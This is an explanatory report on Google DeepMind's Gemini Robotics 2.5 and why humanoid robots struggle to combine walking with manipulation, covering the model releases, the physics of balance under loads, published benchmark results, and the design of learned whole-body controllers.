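# Combining walking and manipulation in humanoid robots controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5

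## What Google DeepMind announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 10 November 2026. The model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs the movements a robot needs to follow the instruction. It can control robots as different as a pair of tabletop arms and a humanoid, a robot with legs, torso, arms and hands in roughly human proportions. In her launch post, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company's head of robotics, Carolina Parada (2026), presented the model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

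Google DeepMind's claim for humanoids is about combining walking and manipulation. Many robots can do one or the other, but much of the work in a house or factory requires both at once. To empty a waste bin, a robot has to walk to it, bend down, grip it, carry it somewhere and tip it out, all without falling. Sweeping is even harder to split into walking and hand movements, because the feet and the broom move together. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company's web page introducing the model family, describes control of whole humanoid bodies "from feet to fingertips" and planning that includes "coordinating with humans and other robots". Most of this was already true, or at least claimed, of the version released in July 2026.

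### The vocabulary

*Locomotion* is moving the body from place to place, which in this report always means walking on two legs. *Manipulation* is grasping, moving and using objects with hands or grippers. A *whole-body task*, such as carrying a bin and emptying it, requires the legs, torso, arms and hands to work together. Sorting rubbish at a table is not a whole-body task, even if a humanoid does it, because the robot only has to stand while its arms and hands work.

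A *degree of freedom* is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one joint axis. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one, and a human shoulder has three. The simplest grippers, with two flat fingers that close towards each other, have one in total. The five-fingered hand that Google DeepMind used on its humanoid in July 2026 has 22. If each of those axes had only ten possible positions, the hand could take 10²² shapes, far too many for a program to try one by one. This is a large part of why researchers train models on examples to control such hands instead of programming the motions manually.

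Robots also differ in reach, weight, sensors and joint layout. A particular robot body, with all of these features, is called an *embodiment*. The differences matter because a movement recorded on one embodiment does not directly apply to another. For example, seven joint angles recorded from a tabletop arm do not specify where a humanoid's arm should go, and they include no data for its knees. *Motion transfer* is DeepMind's name for training methods that let skills recorded on one embodiment carry over to another. Many of the recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and joint movements.

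Training on such recordings produces a *policy*, a learned rule for choosing the robot's next movement from what it senses and the instruction it is given. The policy can be written as a = π(o, l), where π is the rule, o is the current observation (camera images, joint positions), l is the instruction and a is the next movement. The robot applies the rule repeatedly with fresh observations, so it can adjust its grasp when a cup slides.

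A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy of this kind in the form of a large neural network. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* defines such models as combining image recognition, language processing and action control. A VLA starts from an image and a sentence, much as a chatbot might, but produces motion instead of words. In the strict sense of the name, Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a VLA.

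A VLA handles the movement at hand. For long jobs, Google DeepMind adds an *embodied reasoning model*, or ER model, which is a vision-language model that plans the steps, calls the VLA to carry them out and checks progress. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, gave the example of a person who asks a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish by the local rules. The ER model can look up the rules with Google Search, work out where each object goes and give the VLA one plain-language instruction for each step. It can move things only through the VLA. The model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the version from July, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output (Google DeepMind, 2026).

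Humanoids also need a *whole-body controller*, because a robot on two legs can fall over. This fast, low-level program turns target movements into joint commands while keeping the robot upright. It matters much more for robots that walk than for arms on a fixed base.

*Kitting*, a factory term, means picking parts from bulk bins and placing them in a container in the order an assembly line needs. It is a common test for robots because it is repetitive and useful, and a wrong part is easy to spot.

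### Four releases in twenty months

The first Gemini Robotics came out on 12 March 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) trained it mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, and adapted it to other robots, including the humanoid Apollo. Version 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025. It divided the work between an ER model and a VLA that can write out its reasoning before it moves, and Apollo could do some tasks that the model had been trained on only with ALOHA 2. Version 2, released on 30 July 2026, was the first to control a humanoid's legs as well as its upper body. Version 2.5 came out on 10 November 2026. Its headline improvements were dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning.

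The most important step for walking and manipulation came in July. Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the earlier models had controlled a humanoid's upper body for table-top tasks, and that version 2 could control the entire robot "for the first time". The widely reported demonstration in which a humanoid fetched a watering can and put it on a low shelf used version 2.

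It is harder to tell what is new in the November material. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the page for the July family, had nearly the same text as the page now headed 2.5. Both have the same or nearly the same lines about feet and fingertips, about screwing in a light bulb and tying knots, and about two robots dividing the work of a single task. In several places the company only deleted the "2" after "Gemini Robotics". The captions of the video clips on the 2.5 page give no version number, so the clips may show 2.5 or reused July footage, and they are not evidence that 2.5 can do anything version 2 could not.

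Google DeepMind's 2.5 page doesn't mention chores like emptying bins or sweeping. The closest demonstrations that can be tied to a specific version all date from July and used version 2. Bonk (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, described a company video of robots cleaning up trash and picking up watering cans. According to *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an article on the industry site humanoid.guide, the company also tested version 2 on tying a trash bag and on a task with a dustpan, the closest published test to sweeping. It would be odd if 2.5 had lost these abilities.

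Coordinating with people and other robots is also a job for the ER model, which the company's 2.5 page mentions without a version number. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a humanoid and a two-armed robot working together, but that work belongs to the July release.

Two claims are specifically about version 2.5, and both appear on a separate page about the VLA alone, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company says the model balances the robot's centre of gravity as it moves, so that the robot can step, squat and bend instead of reaching from a fixed stance. It also claims "human-level dexterity" with hands of 22 degrees of freedom. This second claim marks a change from July, when Parada described human-level dexterity as something the team was still working towards. Version 2 had also failed more often than it succeeded on several of the hand tasks in its own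 tests. The page gives no success rate with the new claim, so readers cannot tell from it how much closer the team came to human-level dexterity in a little over three months.

### Apollo 2

The humanoid in the July demonstrations is Apollo 2, made by Apptronik, a robotics company in Austin, Texas. Google DeepMind has used Apptronik's robots since the first Gemini Robotics. In the 2025 releases, the robot was the original Apollo, which used only its upper body.

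A robot's size and strength determine how far a load can pull it off balance. The original Apollo, which Apptronik introduced in 2023, is about 1.73 metres tall, weighs about 73 kilograms and can carry about 25 kilograms. A full load is therefore about a third of the robot's weight, and the robot holds it out in front, where it tips the body forward. The later Apollo 2 may have different figures, but these proportions are a fair guide to the problem.

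Google DeepMind ran Apollo 2 with two kinds of hand, the SharpaWave and the Inspire. The SharpaWave has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, so a pair has 44, not counting the arms and legs. In July, Parada reported that the model could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with it. Humanoid.guide reports that the company used the same checkpoint, meaning one saved state of the trained network, for Apollo 2 with either kind of hand and for the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with simple grippers and no legs. Every result should therefore be reported with the hand used, because success with a two-fingered gripper on the Franka Duo is weak evidence of how the same network will perform with a five-fingered hand on a humanoid.

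Apollo 2 was also slow in July. Parada conceded that the robots did not yet move fast enough, and wrote that the team was still working on the precision and speed of their hand movements.

### Who can use the models

The ER models are the part of the system open to developers. Developers could try ER 1.5 in preview from September 2025 through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, according to Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. ER 2 became available on AI Studio on its launch day in July 2026, with a private preview for business customers on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

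Google DeepMind has restricted access to the VLAs, which control the robots' movements. It gave version 1.5 to selected partners and version 2 to early-access partners, and it has a waitlist for people who want to test version 2.5.

The July family also included a smaller VLA, On-Device 2, which runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network connection. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes a model for "general-purpose robotic manipulation" that is open to a select group of trusted testers. Whole-body control is outside its scope, so the model is not made to control a robot that walks out of Wi-Fi range. Google DeepMind promises that new two-armed robots need only a few hours of adaptation, but does not extend that promise to new humanoids that walk.

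Because of this split, a university group without a robot can test how well ER 2 plans a job or judges whether a step has worked. The group would need to be a partner and have a humanoid to test whether the VLA can walk the robot to a shelf and put something down there. For now, the published figures on walking and manipulation together come from Google DeepMind's own tests.

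## Why a robot that can walk and can grasp fails when it must do both

The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) treats walking across a flat floor as a skill that engineers have mastered, and plenty of robots can grasp things on a table. But a humanoid that can do both often walks up to an object and misses it, or grasps it well and then cannot carry it away. Some of these failures have mechanical causes that would affect any two-legged robot, whatever its software. The rest arise because robots usually learn one skill at a time.

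### Hands and feet share one body

The bolts that hold a factory arm to the floor counter the reaction force when the arm swings, so the base stays still. A humanoid has only the pressure and friction under its feet to do this. When it swings an arm forward, its torso moves back a little, and when it takes a step, its torso and hands rock.

Whether that matters depends on how fast a small disturbance grows. The usual simplified model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at one point on top of a weightless leg. In one horizontal direction, the motion follows

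acceleration = (g/h)(x − p)

where x is the position of the centre of mass, h is its height above the floor and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The point of support, p, is the spot on the floor where the combined push of the ground on the feet acts. The robot can move p by pressing harder with its toes or heels, but p cannot leave the area that the feet cover and enclose. If the centre of mass is exactly above p, nothing happens. If it is slightly ahead, it accelerates forward, and the further it gets the harder it accelerates.

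In *Koopman DCM*, Caron (2026) combines position x and speed v into one quantity, ξ = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h), and shows that while p stays fixed, the gap between ξ and p grows as e^(ωt). Roboticists also call ξ the capture point, because the robot would have to put its foot there to come to a stop. With h = 0.9 m, ω is about 3.3 per second, so an uncorrected error grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds, and an error of 1 cm reaches about 20 cm after 0.9 seconds. That is roughly as far as a human-sized foot reaches in front of the ankle, and by then only a step can keep the robot from falling.

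When a 70-kilogram robot holds a 5-kilogram bin half a metre ahead of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 5 × 0.5 / 75 = 0.033 metres, or 3.3 centimetres. A robot that predicts this shift can lean back slightly or press with its toes. If it does neither, the combined centre is about 12 centimetres ahead of the point of support after 0.6 seconds. The robot cannot determine the weight of a closed bin before lifting it, so it has to correct while the error is already growing. The original Apollo's full load of 25 kilograms, held at the same distance, would shift the combined centre by almost 13 centimetres.

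The pendulum model is also least reliable in whole-body tasks. It assumes that the centre of mass stays at a constant height and that the body's rotation about that centre does not change. Squatting breaks the first assumption and swinging the arms breaks the second. Crouching also leaves the robot less time to correct an error. If the centre of mass settles at 0.6 metres, an error grows 2.7-fold every 0.25 seconds instead of every 0.3.

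Disturbances also travel from the feet to the hands. If the torso sways by 2 degrees, a hand 0.8 metres from the hip moves by 0.8 × sin 2° = 0.028 metres, or 2.8 centimetres, which is enough to miss a handle.

Real robots shake a good deal when they walk. *Hold My Beer* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) measured the hands of a Unitree G1, a common research humanoid, running its maker's walking controller. While the robot was only stepping in place, its hands accelerated at about 5 m/s² on average, which is half the acceleration of gravity and more than ten times the human level. *SEEC* (2025) tested a different humanoid holding a chain. Without compensation for the body's motion, the chain swung in wide arcs until it dropped from the hand.

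Arms are quick enough to cancel much of this, and learned balance controllers can make them do so. But steady hands need a base that barely moves, and walking moves the base. Legs also correct slowly, at the pace of steps, because they can act only through their contact with the floor. Li and colleagues found that when they trained a single policy to do both, prioritizing walking made the hands less steady, while heavily penalizing unsteady hands spoiled the walking.

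### Skills learned apart

A grasping policy usually learns from demonstrations in which the robot's base stands in one place or a few places. The object appears in about the same part of the camera image each time, and the arm makes about the same reach. When the robot walks up to the object by itself, the object's position in the image and the reach both vary.

Wheeled robots are useful for studying this problem because poor balance doesn't explain their failures. In *N2M*, Chai, Lee and Lim (2025) tested a wheeled robot in a simulated kitchen, using two policies for closing a drawer. From the exact spot where the demonstrations had taken place, the policies succeeded in 93% and 97% of trials. From spots chosen only so that the arm could reach the drawer, they succeeded in 16% and 15%, even though the arm could physically do the job in nearly every trial. Each figure comes from 300 trials.

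Some manipulation policies tolerate very little error in the position of the robot's base. In *Mobi-π*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained policies from a single base position and then added random errors to it. Errors with a standard deviation of 3.1 centimetres halved the success rate for turning a stove knob. A 2-degree sway moves a humanoid's hand about as far, but it comes and goes, whereas a displaced base shifts the camera and the arm together for the whole attempt.

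A larger model does not remove the problem. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (Zheng, Cao and Liu, 2026) tested π0.5, a well-known VLA, on eight tasks with doors and drawers in simulated kitchens. The robot started between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. The VLA completed 19.2% of trials when it ran from the robot's starting position. When the robot first learned where to stand, the same VLA with the same weights completed 47.0%. The paper also tested four policies from the same 100 positions around a refrigerator, and each had its own pattern of good and bad places to stand. A walking program therefore cannot aim for a single right spot in front of a refrigerator, because the right spot depends on which policy will do the grasping.

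People can't easily guess where the robot should stand either. Chai and colleagues asked participants to position a real robot without telling them how the policy had learned its task. The participants chose badly at first but improved over several trials as they learned which positions worked for the policy. Training driving and grasping together could help, but it needs a lot of data. Yang and colleagues used 1,500 demonstrations per task, five times as many as the grasping policy had needed, and the jointly trained policy still did poorly in rooms with an unfamiliar layout.

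Walking policies also have gaps. Most learned walking controllers are rewarded in training for matching a commanded speed, not for reaching a position. That suits long, regular walks, but manipulation needs short moves, frequent stops and small adjustments of the torso. *REFINE-DP* (2026) points out that a controller that tracks speed can build up an error in position over time.

A policy that learned to walk with empty hands also has no training with a weight that pulls forward or a door that pushes back. In *HAFO*'s (2025) tests on a real humanoid, going from 1 kilogram in one hand to 1 kilogram in each nearly doubled one comparison controller's arm error, from 0.28 to 0.53, but barely changed its walking error. Light loads may therefore affect the arms before the legs. Heavy loads affect the legs too. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs*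 (2025), an unexpected load of 32% of body mass slowed the robot under all three methods tested. Apollo's full load is a similar share of its weight, but the robot in that experiment weighs under 2 kilograms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The failure, measured on a real humanoid

The clearest measurement of this failure comes from *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AgiBot X2, a humanoid with two-fingered grippers, on three jobs. In the first, the robot grasps a paper bag on a table, steps sideways to a carton, squats and puts the bag in. In the second, it squats to pick up a box, stands, turns and places the box on a cart. In the third, it grips a 50-kilogram cart and pushes it forward. Each job has two steps, and a failure in the first step also counts as a failure in the second. The team ran 25 trials per job in random order, and two judges scored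 them without knowing which system was running.

The useful comparison keeps the vision-language-action (VLA) design the same and changes only the leg controller beneath it. One controller follows target speeds in the usual way. The other takes simple start, stop and turn commands and was trained specifically for short moves while the arms are busy. In a third setup, a person steers the legs with a joystick and then hands over to the model for grasping.

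| Step (successes out of 25) | Speed-tracking legs | Start-stop legs | Person steering legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the bag | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Sidestep, squat, place the bag | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Squat and grasp the box | 16 | 19 | 9 |
| Stand, turn, place the box | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Grab the cart handle | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| Push the cart ahead | 15 | 22 | 22 |

With speed-tracking legs, the robot grasped the bag 22 times but got it into the carton only once, even though the controller could walk. The start-stop version got it in 13 times. Over all three jobs, the speed-tracking version had 36 fewer successes than the start-stop version, and 33 of those were in the second steps, where most of the walking, turning and squatting happens. The team was testing its own controller on one robot, and a difference of one or two successes in 25 means little, but a drop from 13 to 1 is too large to put down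 to luck.

The robot picked up the box only 9 times when a person steered it, which is surprising because someone who can see the room should do better than a program. Probably the operator stopped where a person would want to stand, as the participants in Chai's experiment did, and the grasping policy needed the robot in a different position.

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also measured how accurately the robot stopped. It received a constant command for 5 seconds, at 0.3 metres per second for the walking tests, and then had 10 seconds to settle. After walking 1.5 metres forwards or backwards, the speed-tracking controller left it 24 centimetres from the target on average. After sidestepping, it was 60 centimetres off and its heading was wrong by 0.17 radians, about 10 degrees. These errors are far too large for a policy with a tolerance of 3 centimetres. With the start-stop controller,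 the robot was still 55 centimetres off after sidestepping, but its heading error fell to 0.06 radians. The distance errors may matter less than they seem to, since the VLA can detect that the carton is still too far away and command another step. Correction is harder if the robot veers or stumbles in response to that command.

The team examined 50 failed trials of the better controller for each of four approach movements (advancing, sidestepping, turning and squatting). In the first three, most failures came from the legs. Typically, the robot stopped slightly too early, too late or at the wrong angle, and then could not reach the object or the basket. Collisions and stumbles were much rarer. Squatting failures were split more evenly between wrong body heights and inaccurate arm movements.

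Other humanoid projects have had the same trouble at different points in a task. A robot in *HumDex* (2026) unlatched a door but failed to open it because its legs did not keep walking forward while its arm pushed. In *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), where a simulated humanoid moves several objects in a row, success dropped most between the first object and the second. The robot starts the first attempt in a standard pose on open floor, but it starts the second in whatever posture the first left it in, with objects in the way. Recorded examples can also cause problems. *FetchMan* (2026) describes motion that turns jerky at the boundaries between walking, reaching and handling, because the switch between them depends on a hidden variable. A policy that learns from the camera images therefore has no visible cue for when to switch.

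The failure is not inevitable. In *VioLA* (2026), a single policy completed 31 of 35 humanoid trials without extra training for the tasks, which included folding a coat over one arm and pushing a chair round. GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's publicly released humanoid model, completed none of the trials. There were only five trials per task, and one of the tasks, closing a laptop, may take little walking. An eighth task, left out of the main figure, lowers the policy's score to 31 of 40. Still, the wide gap between the two models suggests that much of the problem lies in training, which researchers can change. Architectures that output leg and arm movements from one network are one attempt to address the problem.

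### Emptying a bin, phase by phase

Emptying a bin needs most of the movements that Google DeepMind (2026) listed in July for version 2: walking, crouching, stretching and handling objects. The job has six phases.

| Phase | Legs | Torso | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Stop within a few centimetres, facing the bin | Keep the camera on the bin | Stay clear of furniture |
| Bend and grip | Squat and hold that height | Lean forward without tipping | Reach below knee height and close on the rim |
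| Lift | Straighten while the point of support moves forward | Bring the load in close | Hold an unknown weight |
| Carry | Walk with the load, perhaps without a view of the floor | Lean back to offset the weight | Keep the bin level |
| Tip | Stand still and shift pressure between toes and heels | Lean or twist towards the container | Hold the rim with one hand and raise the base with the other |
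| Put back | Walk and squat again, now with little weight | Return to an upright posture | Set the bin down before letting go |

Stopping errors during the approach leave the robot badly placed to lift. A robot that stops 10 centimetres too far away can still touch the bin, but only at full stretch, which puts its centre of mass near the edge of its support before it has lifted anything.

Tipping out the bin disturbs the robot's balance more abruptly than carrying it does. Suppose the bin weighs 5 kilograms, including 4 kilograms of rubbish, and the 70-kilogram robot holds it out to 0.7 metres to reach over the edge of a larger container. The combined centre of mass is then 4.7 centimetres further forward than it was with empty hands. When the rubbish slides out, that shift falls to 1 centimetre within about a second, and a robot that was leaning back to balance the load is now leaning too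 far back. If the rubbish sticks and then falls all at once, the robot has even less time to correct its posture.

Pedal bins are worse because the robot has to stand on one foot while the other presses the pedal, so its only support is one sole and whatever weight the pedal will bear. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) tested this on a legged robot with an arm. Reaching for a target with a foot on the pedal was one of the situations that disrupted the controller, because the pedal pushed back with a force it could not predict.

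The phases' success rates also multiply. If each of the six phases succeeds nine times in ten, the robot empties the bin only about 53% of the time. The phases aren't independent, though, since a poor stop leads to a poor grip, which is more likely to slip during the carry.

### Sweeping a floor

To sweep, the robot must first walk to the broom and take hold of it. It has to stop within reach, keep its torso steady and grip the handle firmly with its hands some distance apart. Because the broom acts as a long lever, a 2-degree sway of the torso then moves bristles 1.3 metres from the hip by 4.5 centimetres, enough to lift them off the floor or jam them into it.

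During a sweeping stroke, the hands guide the broom and keep an even pressure, the torso turns to lengthen the movement, and the legs brace against a force that comes and goes. If the robot presses on the broom with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of 2 kilograms, and the bristles are 0.8 metres ahead, the floor under the broom carries a little of the robot's weight. The point of support under the feet then has to move back by about 2.4 centimetres, and forward again when the broom lifts at the end of the stroke. The robot has to make this adjustment every second or two, which a walking policy trained with empty hands has never had to do.

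Next the robot moves along the floor in short sideways or forward steps, often with only one foot on the ground, while its torso keeps facing the dirt and its hands keep the broom moving. Each footfall shakes the broom. The robot could avoid this problem by pausing its sweeping for every step, but it would be very slow. The wiping tests in *SEEC* are somewhat encouraging, as the robot kept a steady contact force and wiped cleanly once its controller compensated for the motion of its body.

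The dustpan phase comes last. The robot holds a deep crouch, in which errors grow faster, and leans its torso far forward. One hand presses the pan flat against the floor while the other brushes towards it. Then the robot stands up and carries the pan to a bin without tilting it. Li's team measured average sideways shaking of 5 m/s² at the G1's hands, which would slide most crumbs and scraps off a flat pan. Google DeepMind's dustpan test, which used version 2, belongs to this phase.

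Jiang and colleagues had their robot vacuum up scraps of paper from the floor, a task close to sweeping. Every trial started from the same spot, with the scraps in the same area as in the training examples, so the robot never had to work out where to stand.

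## How a humanoid keeps its balance while its arms work

When a robot lifts a bin or leans on a broom, its whole-body controller has to keep it upright. The controller receives only short-term targets, such as a walking speed, a torso height and a pose for the arms. These can come from a person with a joystick, a planning program or a VLA. Google DeepMind describes the same job when it claims that Gemini Robotics 2.5 balances the robot's centre of gravity as it moves. Other groups have published detailed designs and error figures for their own controllers, most of which they tested on the Unitree G1. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, half as much as the original Apollo, so its load limits don't apply directly to Apollo 2.

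### What the controller receives and sends

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) lists every input to a controller built at Amazon for carrying heavy objects. The controller receives 115 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Fifty-eight are the angles and speeds of the robot's 29 joints. Six give the body's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity, which together show how the robot is tilting. Another 29 are the controller's previous commands, and the last 22 are the targets and the timing of the steps. The controller gets the latest five sets of these numbers at once, so it can detect a trend. It gets no camera image and no measurement of what the robot is carrying.

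The output is a target angle for each of the 29 joints. A simple feedback loop then turns each target into a motor torque:

torque = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × joint speed

The motor behaves like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target angle. A weight in the hand makes the arm sag until the motor pulls hard enough to hold it. To keep a loaded arm level, the controller has to set the target above the intended angle.

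Updates have to be frequent because balance errors grow between them. In the pendulum model, with the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, an error grows by about 7% in 20 milliseconds but by almost 40% in 100 milliseconds. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller made by the chip company NVIDIA in which a planner proposes the next stretch of movement up to 10 times a second, the balancing network runs 50 times a second, and a separate program sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. One pass through the network takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on the robot's own computer.

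### The older method: solving the equations at every instant

Engineers used to write balance as an optimisation problem, and some still do. Many times a second, a computer looks for the joint accelerations, motor torques and ground forces that minimise

Σ wᵢ × (desired accelerationᵢ − actual accelerationᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the robot's simultaneous goals, such as moving a hand, holding the torso level and keeping the centre of mass over the feet. When these goals conflict, the weights wᵢ determine which one the robot compromises on.

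*Experimental Comparison of Whole-Body Control Formulations for Humanoid Robots* (2025) lists the conditions a solution must meet. The motion must obey the robot's equations of motion, the torques must stay within the motors' limits, and a planted foot must not move. The ground can only push on the foot, and friction limits the sideways force. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a contact pressing down with 400 newtons can take about 170 newtons along each horizontal axis before it may slip.

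Computers can solve this kind of problem quickly. *An Efficiently Solvable Quadratic Program for Stabilizing Dynamic Locomotion* (Kuindersma, Permenter and Tedrake, 2013) reports an average of 1,000 solutions a second for a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom. The method is also easy to inspect, because an engineer can see which limit kept the robot from following a command.

Optimisation-based control relies on equations that need the right masses, so they become wrong as soon as the robot lifts a closed bin of unknown weight. *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds corrective torques in the supporting leg to compensate, and reports steadier lifting on a real robot than without them. Most of the field has moved to controllers trained in simulation, a shift that *Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization*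 (2026) describes. Some of these controllers are trained using the older optimisation as a teacher.

### Learning to balance in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy produces movements, a formula scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring movements more likely. Training on a real humanoid would take far too long and break the robot, so researchers use a physics simulator.

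SONIC starts from about 700 hours of recorded human movement. Luo and colleagues converted the recordings to the G1's proportions and removed the movements the robot could not do, which left 611 hours, or over 100 million frames. In the largest training run, 128 graphics processors simulated more than half a million robots for a week, with 4,096 robots on each processor. Each simulated robot tried to copy a recorded movement.

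The reward for copying has several terms of the form

reward = exp(−error² / σ²)

where the error is the distance between where a part of the body is and where it should be, and σ sets how strict the term is. For the head, wrists and ankles, SONIC uses σ = 10 centimetres. If all of them are exactly in place, the term is worth 1. At 5 centimetres off it is worth 0.78, at 10 centimetres 0.37, and at 20 centimetres only 0.02. By then a small improvement earns almost nothing, so the robot would have little to guide it back. A looser term for the body as a whole, with σ = 30 centimetres, still pays 0.64 at that distance.

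Penalties discourage movements that would copy the recording but damage the robot. SONIC subtracts points when joint targets jump from one step to the next, when a joint passes its limit, and when the head or wrists shake. In HULK's training, a fall loses more reward than any of these penalties. The simulation ends the attempt once the body tilts beyond 70 degrees or anything except a foot touches the ground, and the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. Both systems discount future reward by 1% per step, so a reward two seconds away counts for 37% of its value. Training therefore favors acting before a fall becomes unavoidable.

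During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. The critic can use information that no real robot has. For example, *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a controller for work that puts force on the hands, gives its critic the exact force on each hand. The critic is not needed after training, so the finished policy runs on ordinary joint and tilt sensors.

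A policy trained on one perfect simulated robot would probably fail on a real one, so researchers vary the physics in simulation. FALCON's training varies friction between 0.5 and 1.25, scales the mass of each body part by 0.9 to 1.2, and adds up to 3 kilograms to the robot's base or removes up to 1. It also delays commands by up to 20 milliseconds and shoves the robot every five seconds. No fixed response works in all these conditions, so the policy has to infer the current ones from its recent joint readings. For example, an arm hanging below its target is probably carrying something.

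The team then copies the network to the real robot. SONIC reproduced all 124 test movements in simulation and 123 on a real G1, with one attempt at each. The average position error rose from 22 millimetres in simulation to 26 on the real robot, while the average error for the feet rose from 29 to 54. The success rate doesn't account for drift across the room, which matters for manipulation. An attempt failed if the height of the body, hands or feet was off by more than 25 centimetres, and the position errors are measured relative to the robot's own body. A robot that copied every step but drifted half a metre would therefore still pass, even though it would be in the wrong place to pick up an object.

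### One controller or two

A team can train a single policy for all the joints or split control at the waist. A split controller is easier to train, since walking has little in common with holding an arm still. But *PILOT* (2026) warns that the two halves can have conflicting goals, as when the arms reach forward while the legs try to hold the torso back. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) criticises one split design because its legs cannot adapt when an arm movement shifts the load.

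In *AMO*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the legs and waist only, and calculated the arm angles geometrically. They first used an optimiser to find leg and waist positions that put the torso at a chosen height and tilt without tipping the robot over. A small network learned these solutions, and the balancing policy used its output as a guide. As a result, the G1 could bend its torso forward by 90 degrees, although its waist motor alone allows only about 30. Without the guide, the average height error while standing in simulation rose from 1.5 to 11.7 centimetres. However, the arm movements don't take the legs into account, so the robot can't throw out an arm to steady itself as a person would.

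FALCON also uses separate policies for the upper and lower body, but trains them together and gives each policy the readings from every joint. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on a real G1 that walked at 0.5 metres per second with 1.2 kilograms in each hand. All three controllers were trained with forces on the hands.

| Design | Arm error | Walking error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned legs, ordinary motor control for the arms | 1.81 | 0.40 |
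| One learned policy for all joints | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Two learned policies, trained together (FALCON) | 0.39 | 0.42 |

With ordinary motor control, the robot walked well, but its arms were far from their target positions. The single policy positioned the arms more accurately but walked less well, and in simulation it tended to bend the body unnaturally. FALCON positioned the arms most accurately, with almost no loss in walking performance.

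The single policy's poor result may be due more to limited training than to its being a single policy. SONIC is also a single policy, but was trained on a far larger scale. Luo and colleagues compared it with OpenHomie, which learns walking separately from the arms, in simulated runs at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. Most of that gap comes from speeds too high for carrying a bin. In tests up to 2 metres per second, OpenHomie's best version stayed up in 95% of runs. A more telling difference is that OpenHomie stopped improving beyond 8 graphics processors, whereas SONIC kept improving up to 128. However, SONIC's training did not include steady forces on the hands, so its results can't show whether a large single policy would match FALCON with a loaded arm.

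The broadest comparison is in *BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026), which tested a divided controller and a single one on 5,171 recorded movements. The divided controller generally followed the upper body more closely, while the single one was better with the legs and steadier when running. The two also differed in training and in how many joints they moved, so the split at the waist may not explain the whole difference. Baek's team then built a system that switches between them as the movement changes. It completed 85.2% of long sequences of familiar movements and 71.3% of unfamiliar ones.

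In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs with five whole-body controllers, including AMO and SONIC, on simulated household tasks. They found that the choice of controller can also change which VLA performs best, so a humanoid VLA's success rate reflects both the VLA and the controller it was tested with.

### Carrying, pushing and pulling

A steady load is harder to handle than a shove because the robot has to stand and walk differently for as long as the load is there, instead of recovering and returning to its normal posture.

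For a horizontal force, Dang and colleagues give a simple rule for how differently. If something pulls on the robot with force F at height z, the foot has to land further out by

d = zF / (mg)

where m is the robot's mass. A 70-kilogram robot that feels a pull of 100 newtons at a height of 0.9 metres has to place its foot about 13 centimetres further in the direction of the pull. When it pushes a cart, the cart pushes back, so its feet have to land further behind it and its body leans into the work.

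FALCON learns to handle such forces by training with gradually larger ones. Zhang's team calculated the largest force that the arm motors could hold in each pose and kept the training forces below it. For example, if a motor has 20 newton-metres of spare torque and the hand is 0.3 metres from the joint, the limit is 67 newtons. Without these limits, training stalled at 60% of the intended force, and the arm error under the largest forces rose from 0.36 to 0.61. On real robots, FALCON pulled carts with forces of up to 100 newtons and opened doors that needed up to 40, but it was tested carrying only about 2 kilograms (20 newtons) at most.

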